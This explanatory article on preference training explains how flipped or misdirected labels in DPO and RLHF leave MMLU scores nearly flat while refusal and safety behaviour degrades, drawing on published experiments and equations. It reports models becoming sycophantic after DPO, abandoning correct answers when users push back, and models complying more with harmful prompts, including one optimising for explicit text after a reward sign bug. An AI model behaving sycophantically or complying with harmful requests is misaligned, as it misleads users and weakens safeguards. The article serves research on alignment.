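# Why capability benchmarks barely move when preference training is corrupted

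## What is the preference stage, and how can its signal go wrong?

Preference training is a late step in building a language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. They rely on this step to set the model's tone, make it helpful and train it to refuse dangerous requests.

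Suppose a script error swaps the labels in a fifth of a team's preference pairs, so that the answer raters disliked is labeled "preferred". The team trains the model on these pairs and runs its usual tests. The score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, moves by less than a point, so the run looks normal. But the new model refuses fewer harmful requests than it should, and the team won't find out until somebody tests refusals.

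In such a case, it is easy to confuse the claims that the model retained its knowledge, that its benchmark score stayed stable, and that the fault went unnoticed. A model can retain a fact and still be marked wrong for answering in the wrong format. A fault that doesn't change the model's MMLU score may show up immediately on another test.

### From raw text to a finished assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens from web pages, papers and code. The next token in the text is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of signal on different data, training the model to reproduce example answers to prompts, token by token.

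In the preference stage, the signal is relative because each pair records only that one answer ranks above another, and both may be poor. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming, and a program checks the results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR, calls it "a sculptor, not a source", because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

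Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how small a part of training the preference stage can be. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to help them handle long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these stages took about 47 days. SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning together took about nine days, including repeated runs with different settings. The preference data for the smaller Instruct model, with 7 billion parameters, contain about 260,000 pairs.

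Not every model goes through all four stages. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training when they want a model for reasoning or agent work that a program can grade. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps the stage for open-ended quality, which no program can grade. The preference stage governs the behaviour that is hardest to check automatically, so there is no answer key to check a bad label against.

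### The objectives, with one pair worked through

A prompt might ask how to get into a neighbour's house without a key. One answer refuses, and the other explains how to force the lock. The developers want the refusal, so they mark it as preferred. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes similar safety pairs, in which the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer is whatever the SFT model wrote.

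There are two common ways to train on such a pair. The older one first fits a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it a loss that, for a single pair, comes to

$$\ell_R=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training minimises the average of this loss over $\mathcal{D}$, the dataset of pairs. The reward model's score is $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the first answer is preferred.

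If the reward model gives the refusal 2.0 and the lock-forcing answer 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the predicted probability that the refusal wins is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. Swapping the labels raises the loss to 1.70 for the same scores. Training then lowers that loss by raising the lock-forcing answer's score relative to the refusal's.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model itself to maximise

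$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from the dataset and the model's answers to them, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's distribution differs from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

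Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The reward-model loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model alone, which for one pair is

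$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

The ratio $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the trained model, divided by its probability under the reference model. Training again minimises the average loss over all pairs.

At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on the burglary pair is 0.69, whichever answer is labeled "preferred". A correct label pushes the probability of the refusal up and that of the lock-forcing answer down. Swapping the label reverses these pushes without changing their strength.

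Suppose training has made the refusal twice as likely as under the reference model and the harmful answer half as likely, with $\beta$ at 0.5. The loss on the correct label falls to 0.41, while the loss on a swapped label would be 1.10. DPO also gives more weight to pairs where the model's current ranking disagrees with the label, and no term in the formula depends on whether the label is right, so the swapped label would get twice the weight of the correct one.

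The two methods expose a model to bad preferences in somewhat different ways. DPO usually trains the model on a fixed list of answer pairs. In reinforcement learning, as in the *Rufus-Air* recipe, the reward model scores answers that the model writes during training, so errors in the reward model's learned preferences can affect how it scores text that no rater ever saw.

### Four kinds of fault

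Preference labels can go wrong at many points in a real pipeline, partly because people often don't write them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists human annotators, other language models and votes on public web posts as sources of rankings. LLM-jp-4's developers sampled several answers to each prompt, had a judge model score them, and took the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest as rejected (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). A reversed sort in such a script would swap the labels in every pair, while a judge model that misreads one kind of request would swap them in only some pairs.

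The simplest fault is random flipping, where every pair has the same chance of carrying the wrong label, whatever it contains. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) simulates this with a rater who gives the wrong answer a fixed percentage of the time. Because the errors follow no pattern, the correct pairs partly cancel them, and the signal vanishes only when the flip rate reaches one half.

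Flips can also depend on what is in the pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that a fixed rate is unrealistic, since long or hard-to-read answers tire annotators and invite mistakes. They write the probability of the recorded preference as

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of that preference without corruption and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a flip for this particular pair. With $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the recorded probability is 0.74. They estimate $\varepsilon$ from the length of the answers, from how predictable the text is to the model, and from the gap in reward between the two answers.

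*RE-PO* (2025) contains a probable example. The prompt asks for the category of a text. The rejected answer gives the right category number and a short explanation. The preferred answer gives the same number, then adds a series of unrequested problems, many with wrong solutions. RE-PO, a training method that estimates how far to trust each label, gave this label a confidence of about 0.04. A judge that favors longer answers would make this mistake repeatedly, though we can't tell from one pair whether length was the cause here.

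Gao and colleagues dropped the pairs whose two answers a scoring model rated as nearly equal. This improved performance when flips had clustered on those pairs, but it didn't help when flips were random, because every subset of the data then contained the same share of them.

Full inversion reverses every preference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a case at OpenAI in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while it optimised for what raters liked least. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when the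 run had finished. They noticed it because the output was grotesque, and a milder fault would not have produced such output.

In the remaining kind of fault, the labels accurately record people's preferences, but those preferences reward the wrong thing, so there are no label errors to correct. Two popular safety datasets have this problem. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer is the safer of two, but both can be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in 43,452 pairs were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, many comparisons are about helpfulness. In one pair about a senator's home address, the answer that offers to help is preferred to the one that declines. When the same paper used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, 10,931 of 92,840 remained. GPT-4o-mini can misclassify answers, but too many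 pairs were removed for its errors to explain the loss.

The clearest measured case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from two anonymous models. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on Arena votes from 2024. Its MMLU score rose from 55.4 to 55.7, while its average on two safety benchmarks fell from 91.8 to 58.1. They suspect that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. The invented case at the start shows the same pattern, but here it arose without any mistake in the data.

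Reading the preference pairs does not always reveal the problem. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, while MMLU went from 56.3% to 57.5%. They searched the preference data for examples of the behaviour and found none. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

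About half of the pairs took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a small one, and the large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues conclude that DPO passed this difference on to the students through text that looks harmless. They tested only students of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured sycophancy in only one way, so the size of the effect in other settings is unknown.

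Full inversion and misdirected preferences produce systematic errors, which push training in one direction and do not average out with more data. Flips that depend on content behave much like random noise if they fall mostly on close calls of every kind, but they train the model to comply if they fall mostly on refusals.

### How much noise real datasets contain

Every team starts with some errors in its preference data. Gao and colleagues collected published estimates of how often a preference conflicts with a ground truth, such as the judgement of domain experts, and summarised the range as 20 to 40%.

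| Source of the preference | Task or dataset | Preferences in conflict with ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | MT-Bench (multi-turn questions) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 22% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| AI judges | Anthropic helpful and harmless dialogues | about 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
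| Reward models | TL;DR | 21.3–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26.3% |
| Reward models | Meta helpfulness and safety data | 35.5–36.8% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers to questions) | 34.8% |

The disagreement in these figures comes partly from carelessness and partly from honest differences of judgement, so they are not rates of accidentally flipped labels. Raters have to trade accuracy against coverage, grammar and repetition, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that even the OpenAI researchers themselves found it hard to label summaries consistently. A single percentage also doesn't show whether the errors are random or biased in one direction.

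Accidental label corruption can easily go unnoticed. If a dataset disagrees with experts on 25% of its pairs and a script then mistakenly swaps a random fifth of the labels, the disagreement rises to 35%. That rate is still ordinary for this field, so a team that checked only the agreement rate would have little reason to stop.

### What the standard tests measure

MMLU measures knowledge with 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, and a typical scorer marks an answer wrong if it has no recognisable letter. GSM8K measures arithmetic reasoning with grade-school word problems, each of which has a single number as its final answer.

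A refusal test counts how many harmful prompts the model declines. Better versions also count how many harmless prompts it declines by mistake. The test does not measure the quality of the refusals. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), models trained with DPO refused every harmful prompt in Hausa and only 11% of the harmless ones, but 94 to 95% of the refusals were in poor Hausa. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe answer, so a lower rate means a safer model. These prompts are often reworded to get around the model's refusals.

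## Do capability scores stay flat when the preference signal is bad?

To answer this question, an experiment has to vary the preferences, hold the rest of the training fixed, and measure capability and behaviour on the same models. The 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the source of the Chatbot Arena example, comes close. Its models are now several generations old, but it measures knowledge and safety side by side, which most of the later studies do not.

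### One model, fourteen preference datasets

The starting point was Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Meta's Llama 2. Ivison and colleagues trained it with DPO fourteen times, each time on a different preference dataset. The datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. Six of the fourteen results are enough to show the pattern:

| Preference data | MMLU | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
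| None (SFT model) | 55.4 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 ratings, averaged over several aspects) | 55.3 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 55.3 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 |
| HH-RLHF (human raters) | 54.7 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 |
| StackExchange (web votes) | 55.7 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers) | 55.4 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 (volunteers) | 55.7 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 |

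MMLU stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 across all fourteen runs. Thirteen of the scores were within 0.3 points of the SFT model's, and the HH-RLHF run was 0.7 points below it. The standard error of a score near 55% on 14,042 questions is about 0.4 points, so most of these differences could be chance. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the score much more, from 52.0 for the Llama 2 base model to 55.4.

The safety scores range from 58.1 to 93.1, but the twelve datasets that did not come from Chatbot Arena all gave scores between 89.5 and 93.1. The evidence that safety scores can collapse while MMLU scores stay flat therefore comes from just two batches of Chatbot Arena votes, although the two batches agree with each other.

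The Arena votes are a natural analogue of corruption, because they record real preferences rather than label errors. With the 2024 set, the instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.7 and the reasoning score from 47.8 to 50.4, so by these other measures the votes were good training data. The Arena result is therefore a case of systematic misdirection, and it doesn't show what random flips would do to the same model.

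The safety score averages two tests, so it is also hard to tell exactly what went wrong with safety. ToxiGen prompts the model to write hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts the toxic outputs. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 harmless ones that look similar, and the model gets credit for refusing the unsafe prompts and answering the harmless ones. The average fell from 91.8 to 58.1, so the two scores fell by about 67 points combined. The model may have written more toxic text, answered more unsafe prompts, refused more harmless ones, or done some of each.

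MMLU scores moved just as little when the preferences were good. The best dataset overall, UltraFeedback, raised truthfulness by almost 13 points and lowered MMLU by 0.1. Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback by the quality of the models that had written its answers. Training on 10,000 pairs from the strongest, middle or weakest group gave MMLU scores of 55.3, 55.2 and 55.2, respectively. So this stage of training hardly changes MMLU scores, whether the data are good or bad, and the stable score after training on the Arena votes is one example.

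Models from other developers can also match on capability but differ on safety. Llama 2 Chat and Nous Hermes both start from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base, and both score 53.2 on MMLU in the same evaluation, but their safety scores are 91.9 and 43.9, respectively. Their training differs in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about corrupted labels, but it does show that a model's MMLU score is a poor guide to its safety.

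### Coding scores are less stable

The same experiment contradicts the broader claim that capability benchmarks in general barely move. With the 2024 Arena votes, the coding score fell from 45.1 to 37.7, a loss of about a sixth that an ordinary evaluation suite would detect.

The coding score is not a reliable sign of bad preference data, though. Training on StackExchange data lowered it to 39.6 but raised safety slightly. Training on the 2023 Arena votes lowered safety by more than 24 points and raised coding slightly. A team that checked only the coding score would have rejected the StackExchange model and accepted the Arena one.

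Part of the coding loss seems to come from the training method. Ivison and colleagues repeated five of the comparisons with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model against a separate reward model. On equal samples of the Nectar data, the DPO model scored 39.0 on coding and the PPO model scored 45.6. On StackExchange data, the scores were 42.4 and 46.4. MMLU scores differed by no more than 0.7 points between the two methods on any dataset.

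The scoring rule may also matter. The coding tests gave the model ten attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. If preference training makes the ten attempts more alike, the score can fall even when a typical attempt is as good as before. The study does not report single-attempt scores for these runs, so this explanation is a guess.

PPO also reduced the drop in safety. After training on the 2023 Arena votes, the DPO model scored 67.3 on safety and the PPO model scored 79.4, while their MMLU scores were almost the same, at 55.4 and 55.2. How much a given set of bad preferences damages behaviour therefore depends on the training method, and MMLU reflects neither the damage nor the difference between methods.

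MMLU can also stay flat when a model loses capability. In one PPO run on a Llama 3 model, it stayed at about 58 while the average of two reasoning tests fell from 58.6 to 40.6. Longer training had a similar but milder effect. Over three passes through the prompts, MMLU stayed roughly level while scores for grade-school math and following precise instructions rose and then fell.

### The pattern in newer models

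*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence than a single model family can. It covers eight SFT models from six families, each trained with DPO on five public preference datasets separately. TuluDPO and ORPO cover many kinds of task, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming. The table gives each SFT model's MMLU score and the change after training on each dataset.

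| SFT model | MMLU before | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Code-Preference-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.30 | +1.17 | +0.01 | +0.23 | −0.26 | −2.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.41 | +0.69 | +0.71 | +0.91 | −0.03 | +0.41 |
| Apertus 8B | 60.87 | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.50 | −1.02 | −2.93 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.63 | +0.50 | +0.44 | +0.32 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| SmolLM 3 3B | 54.24 | +1.02 | +0.66 | −4.01 | −3.94 | −3.91 |
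| Instella 3B | 57.14 | +1.05 | +0.79 | +0.29 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| SmolLM 2 1.7B | 49.46 | +0.03 | +0.17 | −0.81 | −0.96 | −1.99 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 40.62 | +1.16 | +1.04 | +0.59 | −0.08 | −0.46 |

MMLU scores changed by less than a point in 28 of the 40 runs. They rose by more than a point in five runs and fell by more than a point in seven, with a largest drop of 4.0 points. Scores therefore typically stay within about a point, but a team can't assume that they will for a given model and dataset. *FocalPO* (2025) also reports lower MMLU and GSM8K scores after DPO.

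The losses do not correspond to label errors. Djuhera and colleagues used a separate reward model to check whether the preferred answer in each pair was better. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model agreed with the label for only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors in code are easy to spot.

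Training on TuluDPO raised MMLU scores in all eight models, even though at least a fifth of its labels conflicted with a reward model's scores. Code-Preference-Pairs, whose labels were more consistent with those scores, lowered MMLU by about two to four points in four of the models. The reward model can be wrong, and the datasets differ in much besides their labels. Still, if label errors were the main influence on MMLU, TuluDPO should have done worse than Code-Preference-Pairs. The drop is more likely due to the narrow subject matter of the programming data.

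SmolLM 3's results are unusual. It scored between 50.2 and 50.3 on MMLU after training on each of three quite different datasets, and its GSM8K score rose in all three runs. It would be a strange coincidence if each dataset had caused the same loss of knowledge. A shared cause, such as a change in how the model formats its answers to multiple-choice questions, would better explain this, though the published scores can't confirm it.

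Math scores changed much more than knowledge scores, and mostly rose. After training on TuluDPO, the eight models gained between 2 and 13 points on GSM8K. OLMo 2 1B gained the most, rising from 37.2 to 50.4, while its MMLU score rose by 1.2 points. Preference training can clearly change a capability score, so MMLU's stability is more a property of knowledge tests than of capability benchmarks in general.

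Djuhera and colleagues also built a cleaner mixture, UltraMix, by selecting pairs from all five datasets. They kept pairs with well-written prompts and a preferred answer that the reward model also scored higher, then restored some pairs to keep the range of tasks broad. For the six models with their own published SFT versions, the best version of UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 0.4 to 1.7 points on MMLU and by 1.3 to 4.3 points on GSM8K. Cleaning the data helped a little, but the gains can't be attributed to better labels alone because UltraMix also changed the prompts and tasks.

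The forty runs in this study support the claim that knowledge scores usually stay stable across preference datasets that vary in quality. They can't show whether the models' safety also changed, because none of the fourteen benchmarks tests refusals or toxic output.

### Removing the careless labels

Training on the same preferences with and without the unreliable ones isolates label noise more cleanly. Cai and Li (2025, *Users as Annotators*) did this for a hypothetical service that asks its users which of two answers they prefer. They simulated 400 users with 50 labels each. An attentive user chose the answer that a strong reward model scored higher, and a careless user often picked at random.

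In the first simulated population, a fifth of the users paid attention only 20% of the time and the rest 98% of the time, so about 18% of all labels were random. Since a random choice is right half the time, this corresponds to a flip rate of about 9%. In the second population, attention varied smoothly around an average of 75%, which corresponds to a flip rate of 12.5%. Both rates are low compared with the disagreement in many real datasets.

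Cai and Li trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO once on all the labels and once on only those from the 80% of users their method judged most attentive. Across two sets of prompts and both populations, filtering raised MMLU scores by 0.4 to 1.2 points. It raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points, where the win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original's.

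A further test removed the guesswork by selecting users according to their true, simulated attentiveness. It used the second population and three different pairings of the models that wrote the answers:

| Answers written by | Win rate, all users | Win rate, truly attentive users | MMLU, all users | MMLU, truly attentive users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 58% | 67% | 71.3 | 71.9 |
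| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 60% | 67% | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 7B | 59% | 67% | 71.1 | 71.8 |

Better labels improved the win rate by 7 to 9 percentage points and MMLU by less than one point. This fits the overall pattern, but the MMLU differences all favored better labels, so even modest random noise may slightly lower the knowledge score.

The measurements are too coarse to show whether capability scores stay flat when the preference signal is bad. Cai and Li list two MMLU scores for the model before DPO, 70.4 in the experiments with one prompt set and 71.1 in those with the other. If both are for the same checkpoint, the 0.7-point gap is as large as most of the effects of filtering. The GSM8K scores are all whole or half percentages, which is consistent with a sample of 200 questions. In a sample that small, chance alone can move a score by two points or more.

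The main experiments also contain no safety test. The win rate shows that bad labels made the answers less appealing, but not whether they made the model more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

### No direct test at several flip rates

The most direct test would flip a growing share of the preference labels in one dataset, train the same SFT model on each version, and measure knowledge and refusals each time. No such experiment has been identified so far, though one may exist in the appendix of a paper on robust training. For now, the claim that MMLU stays within a point under corrupted preferences is based on comparisons between datasets and on simulations with fairly little noise.

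Many experiments have deliberately flipped preference labels, usually to show that a new training method copes with noise better than DPO, so they measure what DPO is meant to improve. Xu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels for a one-billion-parameter model and reported win rates and how accurately the model ranked clean pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares models trained on flipped labels with a DPO model trained on clean ones. Ordinary DPO trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of these comparisons at a flip rate of 10% and 34.5% at 30%. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also tests its method with injected noise, and its main results are win rates in chat.

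*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tracks a benchmark score as label noise rises, but it tests the reward model. With clean labels, the reward model picked the better of two answers 84.3% of the time on RewardBench. This fell to 80.4% with 25% random noise and to 53.2%, barely better than chance, with entirely random labels.

Ivison and colleagues trained language models against two reward models of the same size, which scored 61.0 and 79.8 on RewardBench. The resulting language models averaged 62.2 and 61.6, respectively, across the whole set of evaluations. The gap of nearly 19 points between the reward models had almost no effect on the language models' average score, and the one trained with the lower-scoring reward model did slightly better.

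*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. They flipped 0, 10, 20 and 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that Pythia-2.8B models trained on it with DPO gave more unsafe answers as the rate rose. But they measured knowledge on a different model, Llama 3.2 3B, trained without added flips, using 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With so few questions, the standard error is more than a point, so even if they had given this test to the models trained on flipped labels, they could easily have missed a one-point change.

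Running MMLU on the existing Pythia models would probably not fill the gap. Pythia is old and small, so it is likely to score close to 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, which would leave little room for the score to fall. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same safety data. Training that model at the same four flip rates, then running the full MMLU test and the same safety measures, would test the claim directly.

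## What does a corrupted preference signal change instead?

When the labels in a safety dataset are wrong, DPO teaches a model less about refusing harmful requests. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by flipping labels at random and training each Pythia-2.8B model on 26,874 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their experiment has no matching MMLU score.

### Safety at rising flip rates

Each model answered 798 attack prompts, and two classifiers, MD-Judge and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, separately labeled every answer safe or unsafe. GPT-4.1 mini also compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers. The safety win rate is the share of these comparisons in which GPT-4.1 mini rated the model's answer safer.

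| Training | Attack success (MD-Judge) | Attack success (Nemotron) | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 26.9% | 40.2% |
| DPO, no flips | 57.1% | 19.2% | 44.2% |
| DPO, 10% flipped | 60.8% | 17.4% | 45.1% |
| DPO, 20% flipped | 66.3% | 23.9% | 43.2% |
| DPO, 30% flipped | 69.1% | 25.2% | 41.8% |

Clean DPO lowered the attack success rate by 16.2 points, as judged by MD-Judge. Flipping 10% of the preference labels shrank this reduction by 3.6 points, flipping 20% by 9.2, and flipping 30% by 11.9. The model lost about 23%, 57% and 74% of its safety gain, respectively.

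The Nemotron scores improve slightly at a flip rate of 10%, but 61% of the gain is lost at 20% and 77% at 30%. With 798 prompts, each attack success rate has a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 1.8 points, so neither classifier gives clear evidence about the 10% model. The two classifiers give very different attack success rates for the untrained model, 73% and 27%, but fairly similar estimates of the share of the gain lost at the higher flip rates.

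Simple arithmetic predicts part of this loss. At the start of training, each flipped pair cancels a correct one, so with a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ the average push is only $1-2\varepsilon$ times as strong as with clean labels. Flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30% therefore leave 80%, 60% and 40% of the push. If the safety gain were proportional to the push, the model would lose 20%, 40% and 60% of that gain. The measured losses at the 20% and 30% flip rates are larger.

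Liu and colleagues propose a mechanism that could explain the difference, based on the extra weight that DPO gives to pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label. They call a pair's margin the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and they compare pairs with margins of at least $m$ to pairs with margins of $-m$ or below. The ratio of the squared gradients from these two groups satisfies

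$$\frac{E_{\mathcal N}}{E_{\mathcal P}}\;\ge\;\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\,\kappa\,e^{2m}$$

Here $E_{\mathcal N}$ is the total squared gradient from the contradicted pairs, $E_{\mathcal P}$ is the total from the others, and $\eta$ is the share of pairs that are contradicted. The factor $\kappa$ allows for margins in one group responding more strongly to changes in the model's parameters. With $\eta=0.2$ and $\kappa=1$, the bound passes 1 once $m$ exceeds 0.69 (odds of two to one), so the contradicted fifth of the pairs then contributes more squared gradient than the other four fifths combined. But the bound applies only to the size of the updates, not their direction, so it can't prove that this imbalance is why the model lost more than the simple arithmetic predicts.

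Pythia-2.8B had no safety training before the experiment, so the flipped labels prevented a gain in safety rather than removing an existing safeguard. Even at a flip rate of 30%, both classifiers rated the trained model slightly safer than the untrained one. A typical assistant has already learned to refuse during SFT, and this experiment doesn't test whether random flips would undo that. The Chatbot Arena votes did lower an existing safety score, but they were not random flips.

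One of Liu and colleagues' baselines shows that safety data can also make a model less safe. By MD-Judge's labels, the Qwen2.5-7B base model gave unsafe answers to 32.2% of the attack prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF raised this to 70.6%, while DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 20.6%. Neither run had any added label errors. Most of the preferred answers in this dataset are themselves unsafe, as counted earlier, so a model that imitates them learns to comply with harmful requests. DPO trains on the difference between the two answers, and the preferred one can still be safer when both are unsafe.

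### The same flips do less damage under other training methods

Liu and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on the flipped labels with methods designed to tolerate noise. Dr.DPO limits the influence of high-loss pairs, while their own method, CompassDPO, caps high losses and partly reverses labels that strongly contradict the model's ranking. At a flip rate of 30%, attack success as measured by MD-Judge was 32.0% for Dr.DPO and 22.1% for CompassDPO, both far below the 57.1% for ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. The safety of the resulting model is therefore hard to predict from the flip rate alone.

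The order of the data also matters. CompassDPO did worse when the flipped pairs came early in training than when they were spread evenly, but it still did better than ordinary DPO.

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 40% of the labels in the same dataset and trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B on it. Ordinary DPO's safety win rate fell markedly as the flip rate rose, while their method, ShaPO, held up better. ShaPO trains the model to keep its preferences when the parameters most relevant to safety change slightly.

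This supports the earlier result but isn't an independent replication, because the two papers share several authors and list identical clean-label scores for ordinary DPO. However, for Pythia-2.8B trained with Dr.DPO on clean labels, Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 17.0% and Yang and colleagues report 30.0%, both measured with MD-Judge. Both papers use the same learning rate and $\beta$, so some other detail or chance must account for the 13-point gap, which is larger than the effect of flipping 30% of the labels under ordinary DPO. When runs differ this much, a single figure for each flip rate gives only a rough idea of the true curve.

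### Win rates can fall slowly or collapse

Gao and colleagues had earlier found a gentler decline at low flip rates. They used a 770-million-parameter T5 model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing helpful replies. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the ground truth, which let them set the noise rate exactly. They repeated each experiment five to ten times. Their win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the SFT model's.

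Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above one half. At 50%, the win rate fell below one half, so training on pure noise was worse than no preference training. At that rate the flips cancel on average, but the individual updates still move the model away from its SFT version.

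This curve fits the arithmetic above. A 10% flip rate leaves 80% of the push in place, and a 40% rate leaves 20%, which disappears at 50%. If a moderate push produces most of the improvement, the win rate will fall slowly at first and then steeply. In the safety experiment, even clean labels improved Pythia-2.8B only modestly, which may be why its performance began to fall at a lower flip rate.

Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: uniform random flips, errors that fall mostly on close comparisons, and errors from an inaccurate reward model. At equal noise rates, all three did similar harm. A stronger KL penalty did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

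Xu and colleagues found much less regular behaviour when the flips depended on features of the answers, such as their length. They trained Pythia-1B on two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The table gives two measures for ordinary DPO. Ranking accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model orders correctly, based on the reward DPO implicitly assigns to each answer. The win rate again compares the trained model's answers with those of its SFT version, this time with the language model DeepSeek-V3 judging.

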